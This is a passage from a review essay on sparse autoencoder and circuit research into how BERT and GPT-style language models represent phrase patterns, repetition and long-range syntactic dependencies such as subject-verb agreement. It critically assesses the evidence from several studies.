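Early SAE work on GPT-style models described a narrower kind of pattern. Bricken and colleagues reported "token in context" features, latents that respond to one token only in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical writing. Such a latent depends on context, as a phrase pattern does, but it has no slot that different words can fill.

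A phrase pattern may be spread over several latents of this kind. One might respond to commas in lists, another to "and" before the last item, and others to particular nouns common in lists. Together they could cover what factor 195 covers alone in BERT. A researcher looking only for a single "list" latent would then miss the pattern.

Some latents do represent a pattern with an open slot. *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* gives the code for the last token of "Let u be f(8). Let w", a typical opening in a mathematics exercise. In this code, a latent for the letter "w" has a coefficient of 4, and a latent for "Let" followed by any single letter has a coefficient of 7. The code thus separates the pattern from the letter that fills it, as a dictionary of phrase patterns should, although this pattern is only two tokens long.

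A latent can cover a fixed string of several tokens without representing a pattern that other words could fill. A discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, a design meant to help latents capture more than the identity of the latest token, gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent for GPT-2. This latent is active on each of the three words, given the text before it.

Cunningham and colleagues offer little on clauses or lists beyond their poorly scoring description about "actions performed by a subject or object".

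The SAE closest to Yun and colleagues' setting uses a bidirectional model. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained an SAE with 3,000 latents on about 80 million words of varied text to find kinds of text that one of two language models predicts better than the other. Each input vector combined the probabilities those two models gave to a word with the word's hidden state from Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents. The reported latents include ones for "who" as a relative pronoun, commas before "and", and "were" in conditions such as "if you were".

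These look like counterparts to factors 25 and 134, but each is limited to one word or punctuation mark, so they are closer to tokens in context. They also reflect more than Longformer's representations, because Tjuatja and Neubig weighted the two probabilities to make up 70% of each vector's magnitude and kept only latents on which the two models differed clearly. The latent for "who" is on the list because the chat version of Llama 2 predicted the word better than the base version did. A latent for lists could have gone unreported if both models handled lists equally well. The results also varied with the random seed.

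### LinguaLens

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) started instead from textbook constructions and searched for latents that matched them. They chose 145 linguistic features, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, including relative clauses, coordination, appositives (a noun phrase that renames another) and cleft sentences such as "it was the dog that barked". For each feature, they assembled 50 sentences that have it and 50 minimally edited versions that don't. They then ran all the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B with an SAE at each of its 32 layers.

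Two probabilities measure how well a latent matches a feature. Sufficiency is how often adding the feature turns the latent on, among pairs where the edited sentence leaves it off. Necessity is how often removing the feature turns the latent off, among pairs where the original sentence has it on. Suppose a latent is active only on the original in 36 pairs, on both sentences in 5 and on neither in 9. Its sufficiency is 36/45, or 0.80, and its necessity is 36/41, or 0.88. Jing and colleagues rank latents by the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.84. (By their definition, a latent counts as "on" if it reaches its median activation. For most latents in a sparse code that median would be zero, and every sentence would qualify, so they presumably used some other threshold in practice.)

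For English syntax, the selected latents averaged 0.79 for sufficiency, 0.87 for necessity and 0.82 for the combined score. These are good scores, but Jing and colleagues picked the latents and scored them on the same 50 pairs, and with so many latents to choose from, some would score well by luck. The averages cover everything they class as syntax, including linking verbs and direct objects, with no separate scores for relative clauses, coordination or appositives.

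The researchers also tested three features further. The latent for intransitive verbs was active on 74 of 80 sentences with such a verb and on none of 320 sentences with transitive, ditransitive, linking or modal verbs. The second result is surprisingly clean, since sentences with modal verbs often contain intransitive verbs too, as in "she can swim". The researchers may have chosen control sentences without this overlap, which would make the test easier than ordinary text.

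A more basic problem is that these tests may not distinguish a construction from the word that marks it. One of the study's pairs for "be" as a linking verb changes "My grandmother was a nurse" to "My grandmother worked as a nurse". A latent for the word "was" would pass this test as easily as a latent for linking verbs. Most ways of removing a relative clause also remove "who", "which" or "that", so a latent for the relative pronoun could be mistaken for one that represents the clause. Relative clauses without a pronoun, such as "the book she read", would make a better test. Jing and colleagues found that English and Chinese shared fewer latents for syntax than for meaning and language use, which would be expected if many of the syntactic latents are tied to each language's marker words.

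The interventions provide little evidence about clauses either. The linking verb is the only syntactic feature with published results. When the researchers raised its latents to a fixed high value, a language model judge found linking verbs more prominent in 52% of outputs, compared with 24% when they raised random latents. When they set the same latents to zero, the judge found linking verbs less prominent in 48% of outputs, compared with 40% for random latents. With 50 trials per latent, the second difference could easily be due to chance.

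In a separate analysis of 50 sentences, the latents for past tense were among the most active at layers 0 to 2, and those for relative clauses at layers 3 to 8. This matches the order in BERT, where Yun and colleagues found that patterns came after single words, but the patterns here appear much earlier relative to the model's depth.

### Clauses in the model and clauses in the dictionary

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, asked whether SAE latents detect grammatical violations. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 13 phenomena. One of these is the filler-gap dependency, such as the link between "the vase" and the missing object of "broke" in "the vase that she broke". For each phenomenon, they removed the latents that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences. If these latents detect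 violations, removing them should make the ungrammatical sentences more probable and leave the grammatical ones almost unchanged.

Across six GPT-style models, only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, met all three conditions with statistically significant results. For filler-gap sentences in GPT-2, removing 15 latents at layer 10 raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.59 on average, but also raised that of grammatical ones by 0.20. Removing random latents changed either by less than 0.05.

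This is evidence against latents that specialise in grammatical errors. It doesn't rule out latents for the constructions themselves, because a model could represent relative clauses without a detector for faulty ones.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) gives better evidence that models represent clause structure in some form. Without using a dictionary, it swaps learned parts of the hidden state between sentences and finds that models process questions, relative clauses and related constructions in similar ways. If SAEs turn out to have no clean latent for relative clauses, the reason may be the dictionary rather than the model.

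None of these SAE studies trains an SAE on BERT, and none tests for most of Yun and colleagues' patterns, such as runs of adjectives, unit conversions, season names and institutions followed by an abbreviation. LinguaLens comes closest, since its list includes coordination, which would cover listed nouns, and appositives, which resemble the bracketed counterparts of factor 13. Without separate scores for coordination and appositives, the claims about lists and conversions in BERT remain untested. The claim about relative clauses is also untested, and the original evidence for it was weaker than the label suggested.

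### Finding patterns nobody expected

Yun and colleagues saw the unexpected patterns as an advantage of their method. A probe can only confirm a structure that someone has thought to label, and they considered the usual labels, such as parts of speech, too simple to show what a transformer can do. Linguists would be unlikely to build a probe for unit conversions, for example. Yun and colleagues found it mysterious that BERT represents these conversions, but a plausible reason is that doing so helps it predict masked words in training. If "140" is masked in "56 inches (140 cm)", a model that represents the conversion has a much better chance of filling the gap.

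Peng and colleagues revived the argument for SAEs with a more modest definition of "unknown". They count a concept as unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to a question, even if it is familiar once found. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks on a headline. Their sample of 30 concepts found by SAEs consists mostly of topics, such as climate change and postal reform. Only about four concern how something is worded, including "how to" phrases and phrases that stress negation.

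Unexpected patterns are also the hardest to verify. Researchers could check the factor for "left" against a corpus with marked parts of speech, but no corpus marks "doing something again". They also invent the label after reading the examples, and almost any 15 passages from an encyclopaedia have something in common. Solinsky and Pakhomov make a related point when they describe SAE latents as symbols of an unknown, "alien" language, which researchers shouldn't assume have the meanings of English words.

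In Peng and colleagues' examples, a concept that is supposed to predict clicks can be checked against the clicks on new headlines. Yun and colleagues' patterns have no such outside measurement, but some are easy to define exactly. A short search program could find nearly every number and unit followed by another number and unit in brackets, and so measure the precision and recall of factor 13 on ordinary text. The same would work for season names and time spans, but misfortune and the tone of a review would need people to judge each passage.

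Tjuatja and Neubig ran a check of this kind. They used the latents that separated Llama 2 13B from OLMo 2 13B to make eight predictions about which model would more often use a certain string, such as a tab, a comma or "https". They then compared 500 freely generated texts from each model, and six of the eight predictions held. They had chosen latents tied to specific strings because strings are easy to count, so the test didn't include patterns like the conditional "were".

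## Long-range dependencies

Yun and colleagues used the term "long-range dependencies" for a third level of factors, above single words and phrase patterns. The term is narrower in grammar, where it requires a link between two particular words. In "The athlete that the managers like does", the verb "does" agrees with "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is closer. In "What did the managers say that the athlete broke?", the question word "what" is the object of "broke" but comes at the start of the sentence, leaving a gap after the verb.

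Any number of words can separate a subject from the verb that agrees with it. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that this is why a simple statistical model that looks back only a fixed distance can't handle agreement. A language model has to recognise and store the subject's number, move it to the position where it predicts the verb, and use it there to choose the verb's form.

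A dictionary element can also draw on a long stretch of text without linking any two words in it. A factor for war might add up evidence from "battalion", "wounded" and "artillery" across a hundred tokens, and reordering the sentences would hardly change its activation. Changing "athlete" to "athletes" distinguishes elements that link words from those that track a topic, because the edit should greatly change the activation of an element that carries agreement but barely affect one that tracks sport.

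### The high-level factors in BERT

The importance scores of phrase patterns and long-range patterns follow similar curves, so Yun and colleagues sorted these factors by reading their top-activating examples. Their appendix shows about 20 passages for each of four high-level factors at layer 10, labelled repetitive structure (factor 297), someone's birth in a biography (322), war (386) and music production (170). None of the four is a syntactic dependency. The closest candidate elsewhere in the paper is the mid-level factor for relative clauses, but its examples may have more to do with parallel descriptions.

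Factor 322 is one of the two that Yun and colleagues discuss in detail. They argue that it combines several mid-level patterns: a date of birth, a first and last name, a family relation and a career. The passages fit that description well, but the factor may not depend on much text. One passage starts with the end of an article about superconductivity and magnetism, followed by the beginning of an article on Babe Ruth. Another goes from fishing rules for trout streams to the life of a West Virginia lawyer. The earlier articles can't have contributed anything about either person, and the Babe Ruth article gives his name, dates and profession within about 20 words. Two other passages come from the middle of a biography and describe a wedding, with the bride's dates and parents. "A person's dates and relatives" might be a better label, and it describes something closer to a phrase pattern than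 to a long-range dependency.

Factor 297, the other main example, is harder to classify. Its passages include a list of almost identical CD titles, a bibliography of singing textbooks, and an airline's lounge rules, which repeat "class passengers, star alliance" several times. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects two or more nearly identical vectors, regardless of what they represent. Like a dependency, this would be a relation between positions, but it would be based on similarity rather than grammar.

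The variety of subjects supports their reading, since the passages range from a typhoon to Polish literary prizes. But about half of them repeat only a name or title, such as "Krivenko" or "La Mordidita", which is very common in encyclopaedia articles. One of the passages for the war factor uses the surname "Riefkohl" four times, and a reader who found it under factor 297 would probably have accepted it as an example of repetition. It is hard to tell how selective factor 297 is without its activation on ordinary passages like this one. Yun and colleagues edited sentences to test the factor for runs of adjectives, but they report no such test here, though they could easily have replaced the second "Krivenko" with a different surname.

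### Which words raise the activation

Yun and colleagues used LIME to see which words a high-level factor depends on. LIME is a method for explaining a program's output from its inputs alone. They started with a passage in which the factor activates strongly at one token.

1. Make many copies of the passage, and in each one replace a random selection of tokens with a marker for an unknown word.
2. Run BERT on every copy, compute the sparse code at the original token and layer, and record the factor's activation.
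3. Describe each copy by a list of ones and zeros, with a zero for every masked token.
4. Find one weight per token such that the weights of the unmasked tokens in a copy add up to roughly the activation for that copy.

The last step is a weighted ridge regression. In its standard form, it minimises

$$\sum_k \pi_k \,(y_k - w^\top z_k)^2 + \mu \|w\|_2^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the list of ones and zeros for copy $k$, $y_k$ is the activation, and $w$ holds the weights. The second term discourages large weights. The factor $\pi_k$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. Yun and colleagues set it to the cosine similarity between $z_k$ and a list of ones, which is the square root of the share of tokens left unmasked, so a copy that keeps 64% of its tokens counts 0.8. They then keep only the tokens with the largest weights, positive or negative, and run the procedure again on those.

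The resulting saliency map colours each token by its weight. For factor 322, the dates, names, family relations and careers all have high weights. This is better evidence than a list of top examples, because the method changes the text and measures how the activation changes. It can also show that a word 50 tokens away matters.

A saliency map can't show whether two words matter because of each other. Suppose a factor has an activation of 8 when both copies of a phrase are present and 0 when either is missing. If the four combinations of masked and unmasked copies count equally and the penalty is negligible, the best weight for each copy is 2.67. A second factor that adds 2.67 for every copy, without comparing them, gets the same map. Only the activations for the separate combinations distinguish the two factors. Masking one copy takes the first factor from 8 to 0, and masking the other as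 well changes nothing further, whereas the second factor loses 2.67 each time. A saliency map for factor 297 with both copies in red therefore fits either a repetition detector or a factor that responds to song titles.

Masking is also a crude test for agreement. Hiding "athlete" removes the noun's meaning and its role as subject as well as its number, so any of these losses could cause a drop in activation. Replacing it with "athletes" would be a more precise test because it changes little except the number. Text full of unknown-word markers is also unlike anything in an encyclopaedia, so the damage to the text may itself cause some of the changes in activation.

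### Repetition in a GPT-style model

A GPT-style model can use repetition to predict the next word. If "Krivenko" followed "Alexander" earlier in a passage, "Krivenko" is a good guess the next time "Alexander" appears. Researchers call this induction. Attention at the second "Alexander" finds the first one and copies information about the word that followed it.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found latents that take part in induction in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. They trained separate SAEs on its attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and hidden states. They then grouped passages by the model's internal activity when it predicted the next token correctly, and searched for the latents that contributed to the predictions in each group.

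One group consisted of numbered sequences, such as a text with "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3" that has just reached the next "Chapter". Some latents in one layer's attention output, the succession latents, were general and helped raise many different numbers and letters by one. The induction latents were narrow. One was active when a string that had earlier preceded "3" reappeared, and it passed on information about the "3". A succession latent could then help turn this into a prediction of "4".

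Factor 297 differs from these latents in two ways. BERT reads in both directions, so the factor can be active at either copy of a phrase, while a latent in Pythia can respond to a repetition only at the second copy. The latent for "3" is also tied to one token, while Yun and colleagues described a factor that is active regardless of what text is repeated. This second difference may arise partly because the SAE was trained on the attention output. The two copies are compared when the attention weights are computed, but the output mainly contains what was copied from the earlier token, so an SAE trained on it would naturally sort repetitions by the word copied.

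Marks and colleagues excluded passages in which the last token and the correct next token had already occurred side by side, so the induction latents they found help with a task other than plain repetition, in this case counting. Their work supports a weaker version of the claim about factor 297, in which separate latents detect particular repeated items rather than one latent detecting repetition in general.

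### Agreement across a relative clause

Marks and colleagues mainly wanted to trace how a model gets a behaviour right, and they tested their method on subject-verb agreement in four sentence structures. In the final version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added Gemma 2 2B, a much larger GPT-style model with publicly available SAEs.

| Structure | Text before the verb | Correct verb |
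|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

Each sentence has a partner that differs only in the number of the subject, such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees". To measure how much a latent matters, the researchers give it the activation it has in the partner sentence, leave everything else alone, and see how the model's preference between the two verb forms changes:

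$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x).$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence, $a'$ is the latent's activation in the partner, and $m$ is the log-probability of "have" minus that of "has". If $m$ is −2 for the singular sentence and rises to −1.5 after the change, the latent has an effect of 0.5. Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They kept the latents with the largest effects, counting the same latent at two token positions as two nodes. They called these nodes and the connections between them a circuit.

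To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

$M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average value, and $m$ is now the average preference for the correct form. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

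About 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference in Pythia, and about 500 did so in Gemma. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the models' ability to choose the right verb. These figures leave out the first third of the layers, where the latents respond to particular words and so don't carry over to test sentences with other words. They include nodes for the SAEs' errors, the parts of vectors that the SAEs fail to rebuild. Removing the error nodes for the hidden states severely reduced performance, so some of the information about agreement was in the part that the dictionary missed.

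Marks and colleagues then labelled every latent in two smaller circuits for agreement across a relative clause, one with 86 nodes in Pythia and one with 223 in Gemma. They describe two routes. In one, latents detect the number of the main subject and later latents promote any verb form that matches it. In the other, latents that detect the start and end of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the number to the end of the clause, just before the verb. Gemma also has what they call noun phrase number trackers, latents that respond to the number of the main noun in a phrase and stay active on every token until the phrase ends. In "The girls that the teacher sees", a plural tracker would still be active at "sees", even though "teacher" is singular.

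These trackers are the closest counterpart to a dictionary element for a long-range dependency, but each tracker represents only one end of the link. No single latent represents the relation between "girls" and "have", which depends on several latents at different positions and on attention to connect them.

Each labelled circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so about four fifths of the model's preference depends on nodes outside the circuit. Marks and colleagues left those nodes out by choosing a high threshold, to keep the labelling manageable. The labels also come from people reading examples, a method that is particularly unreliable for grammar. When Marks and colleagues asked volunteers from a machine learning forum to describe latents, the volunteers tended to name a subject, such as politics, and overlook a grammatical property, such as plural nouns.

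The overlap between structures is better evidence that the latents represent syntax. In Pythia, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared more than 85% of their latents, although the two constructions have few words in common. But in both constructions, the verb agrees with the first noun. A model that had learned "agree with the first noun" would pass both tests without representing subjects. Testing the model on sentences like "Near the cars, the secretary has", where the subject is the second noun, could rule this out.

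The automatic search that found the induction latents also found a dependency that nobody had specified in advance. In "They asked us to", the word "to" depends on "asked", with "us" in between. Pythia has latents for verbs and adjectives that can take an infinitive directly, as in "They were excited to", and a separate group for objects that can come before an infinitive.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* extends the work on agreement to a larger model. Learning which latents to keep, instead of applying a threshold, produces smaller circuits that recover more of the model's preference.

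### Neurons as an alternative

When Marks and colleagues used neurons instead of latents, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and about 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the preference. A later result from a group led by a different Arora challenges the apparent implication that dictionary learning is almost indispensable for finding a dependency.

A feed-forward step expands a vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and then mixes the results back down to the original size. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the numbers after the mixing. Using the numbers from before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating effects as well, circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B got nearly perfect scores on the same agreement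 tasks and were as sparse as the SAE circuits.

Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head form the main channel for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. They found this circuit using phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", and it also worked for relative clauses and real sentences from Wikipedia, which makes it less likely that the result depends on a template. The head passes grammatical number along a single dimension, a direction with a clear linguistic role that the researchers found without learning a dictionary.

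These results strengthen the case that GPT-style models represent agreement compactly, but weaken the case that SAEs are needed to see this. SAE latents may still be easier to label. Marks and colleagues collected interpretability ratings in which the latents from an agreement circuit scored 62 out of 100 and the neurons scored 30, though these scores are again from after the mixing.

### Plural subjects in Pythia

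Solinsky and Pakhomov returned to Pythia-70M with new SAEs to study grammatical number. They traced a sequence of latents they named "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" and "generate a plural verb", where the matrix subject is the subject of the main clause. Removing such latents from the hidden states of a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to those of a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. They found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

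Pythia uses one latent in the output of its fifth attention step to produce plural verbs only when other words come between the subject and the verb. In "The children play", the hidden state at "children" already contains the subject's number, so the model can predict the verb from there, but in "The children in the park play", attention first has to bring the number to "park". The latent therefore seems to represent a number that attention has moved from an earlier word, which is the second of the three steps that agreement requires.

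Solinsky and Pakhomov also address some weaknesses of the earlier tests. They added 200 pairs of 11-token sentences with longer relative clauses, since the clauses in Marks and colleagues' examples put only about four words between the subject and the verb. They measured many verb pairs at once, because a latent that affects the choice between "has" and "have" may have more to do with the perfect tense than with number. One latent that looked like it represented plurals in general turned out to favour plural words for people, such as "children". They also found that Pythia uses more latents to mark plural nouns than to choose the verb.

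### Words paired with positions

For agreement, a model must represent which noun is the subject as well as which nouns are present. "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so a code with one latent for "actor" and another for "chef" can't distinguish them. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested whether SAEs find latents for combinations such as "actor as subject".

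Their sentences all have the form "the X will V the Y", where X and Y come from a list of 77 occupations and V from a list of five verbs. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on one vector per sentence, and also supervised SAEs with an extra training term that pushed them towards the known combinations. They then measured how often a latent is more active on a sentence that has its combination than on one that doesn't. A latent unrelated to the combination would score about 50%.

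| Model | TopK SAE (%) | Supervised SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5 | 100.0 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1 | 99.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9 | 99.5 |

The supervised SAEs were trained with the correct combinations, so their high scores mainly show that a sparse code can express these combinations. The TopK SAEs reconstructed the vectors about equally well but matched the combinations less closely in every model, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents line up with grammatical roles. The gap is largest in ModernBERT, a successor to the model that Yun and colleagues studied, which is a reason for caution about inferring roles from a BERT dictionary. However, the gap may not be typical of BERT's token vectors, because the ModernBERT vector represents a whole sentence.

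Zhang and McCoy explain the combinations as products of two vectors, one for the word and one for its role, with the same "actor" vector used in both roles. An SAE can't express this shared structure, so it needs a separate latent for each pairing of word and role, which would quickly become impractical for a full vocabulary. But the experiment doesn't test a long-range dependency. The subject is always the second word, so the "subject" role could just mean "second word", and "will" has the same form for singular and plural subjects.

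The grammatical meaning of "long-range dependency" has stronger support than the looser meaning Yun and colleagues used, but that support comes from work on GPT-style models since 2024, not from the BERT dictionary. That work covers agreement much better than it covers question words and their gaps, for which Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald found evidence of shared processing without using a dictionary. For the looser meaning, induction latents support a narrower version of the repetition factor, while the only evidence for the biography factor is still its original examples and saliency maps.
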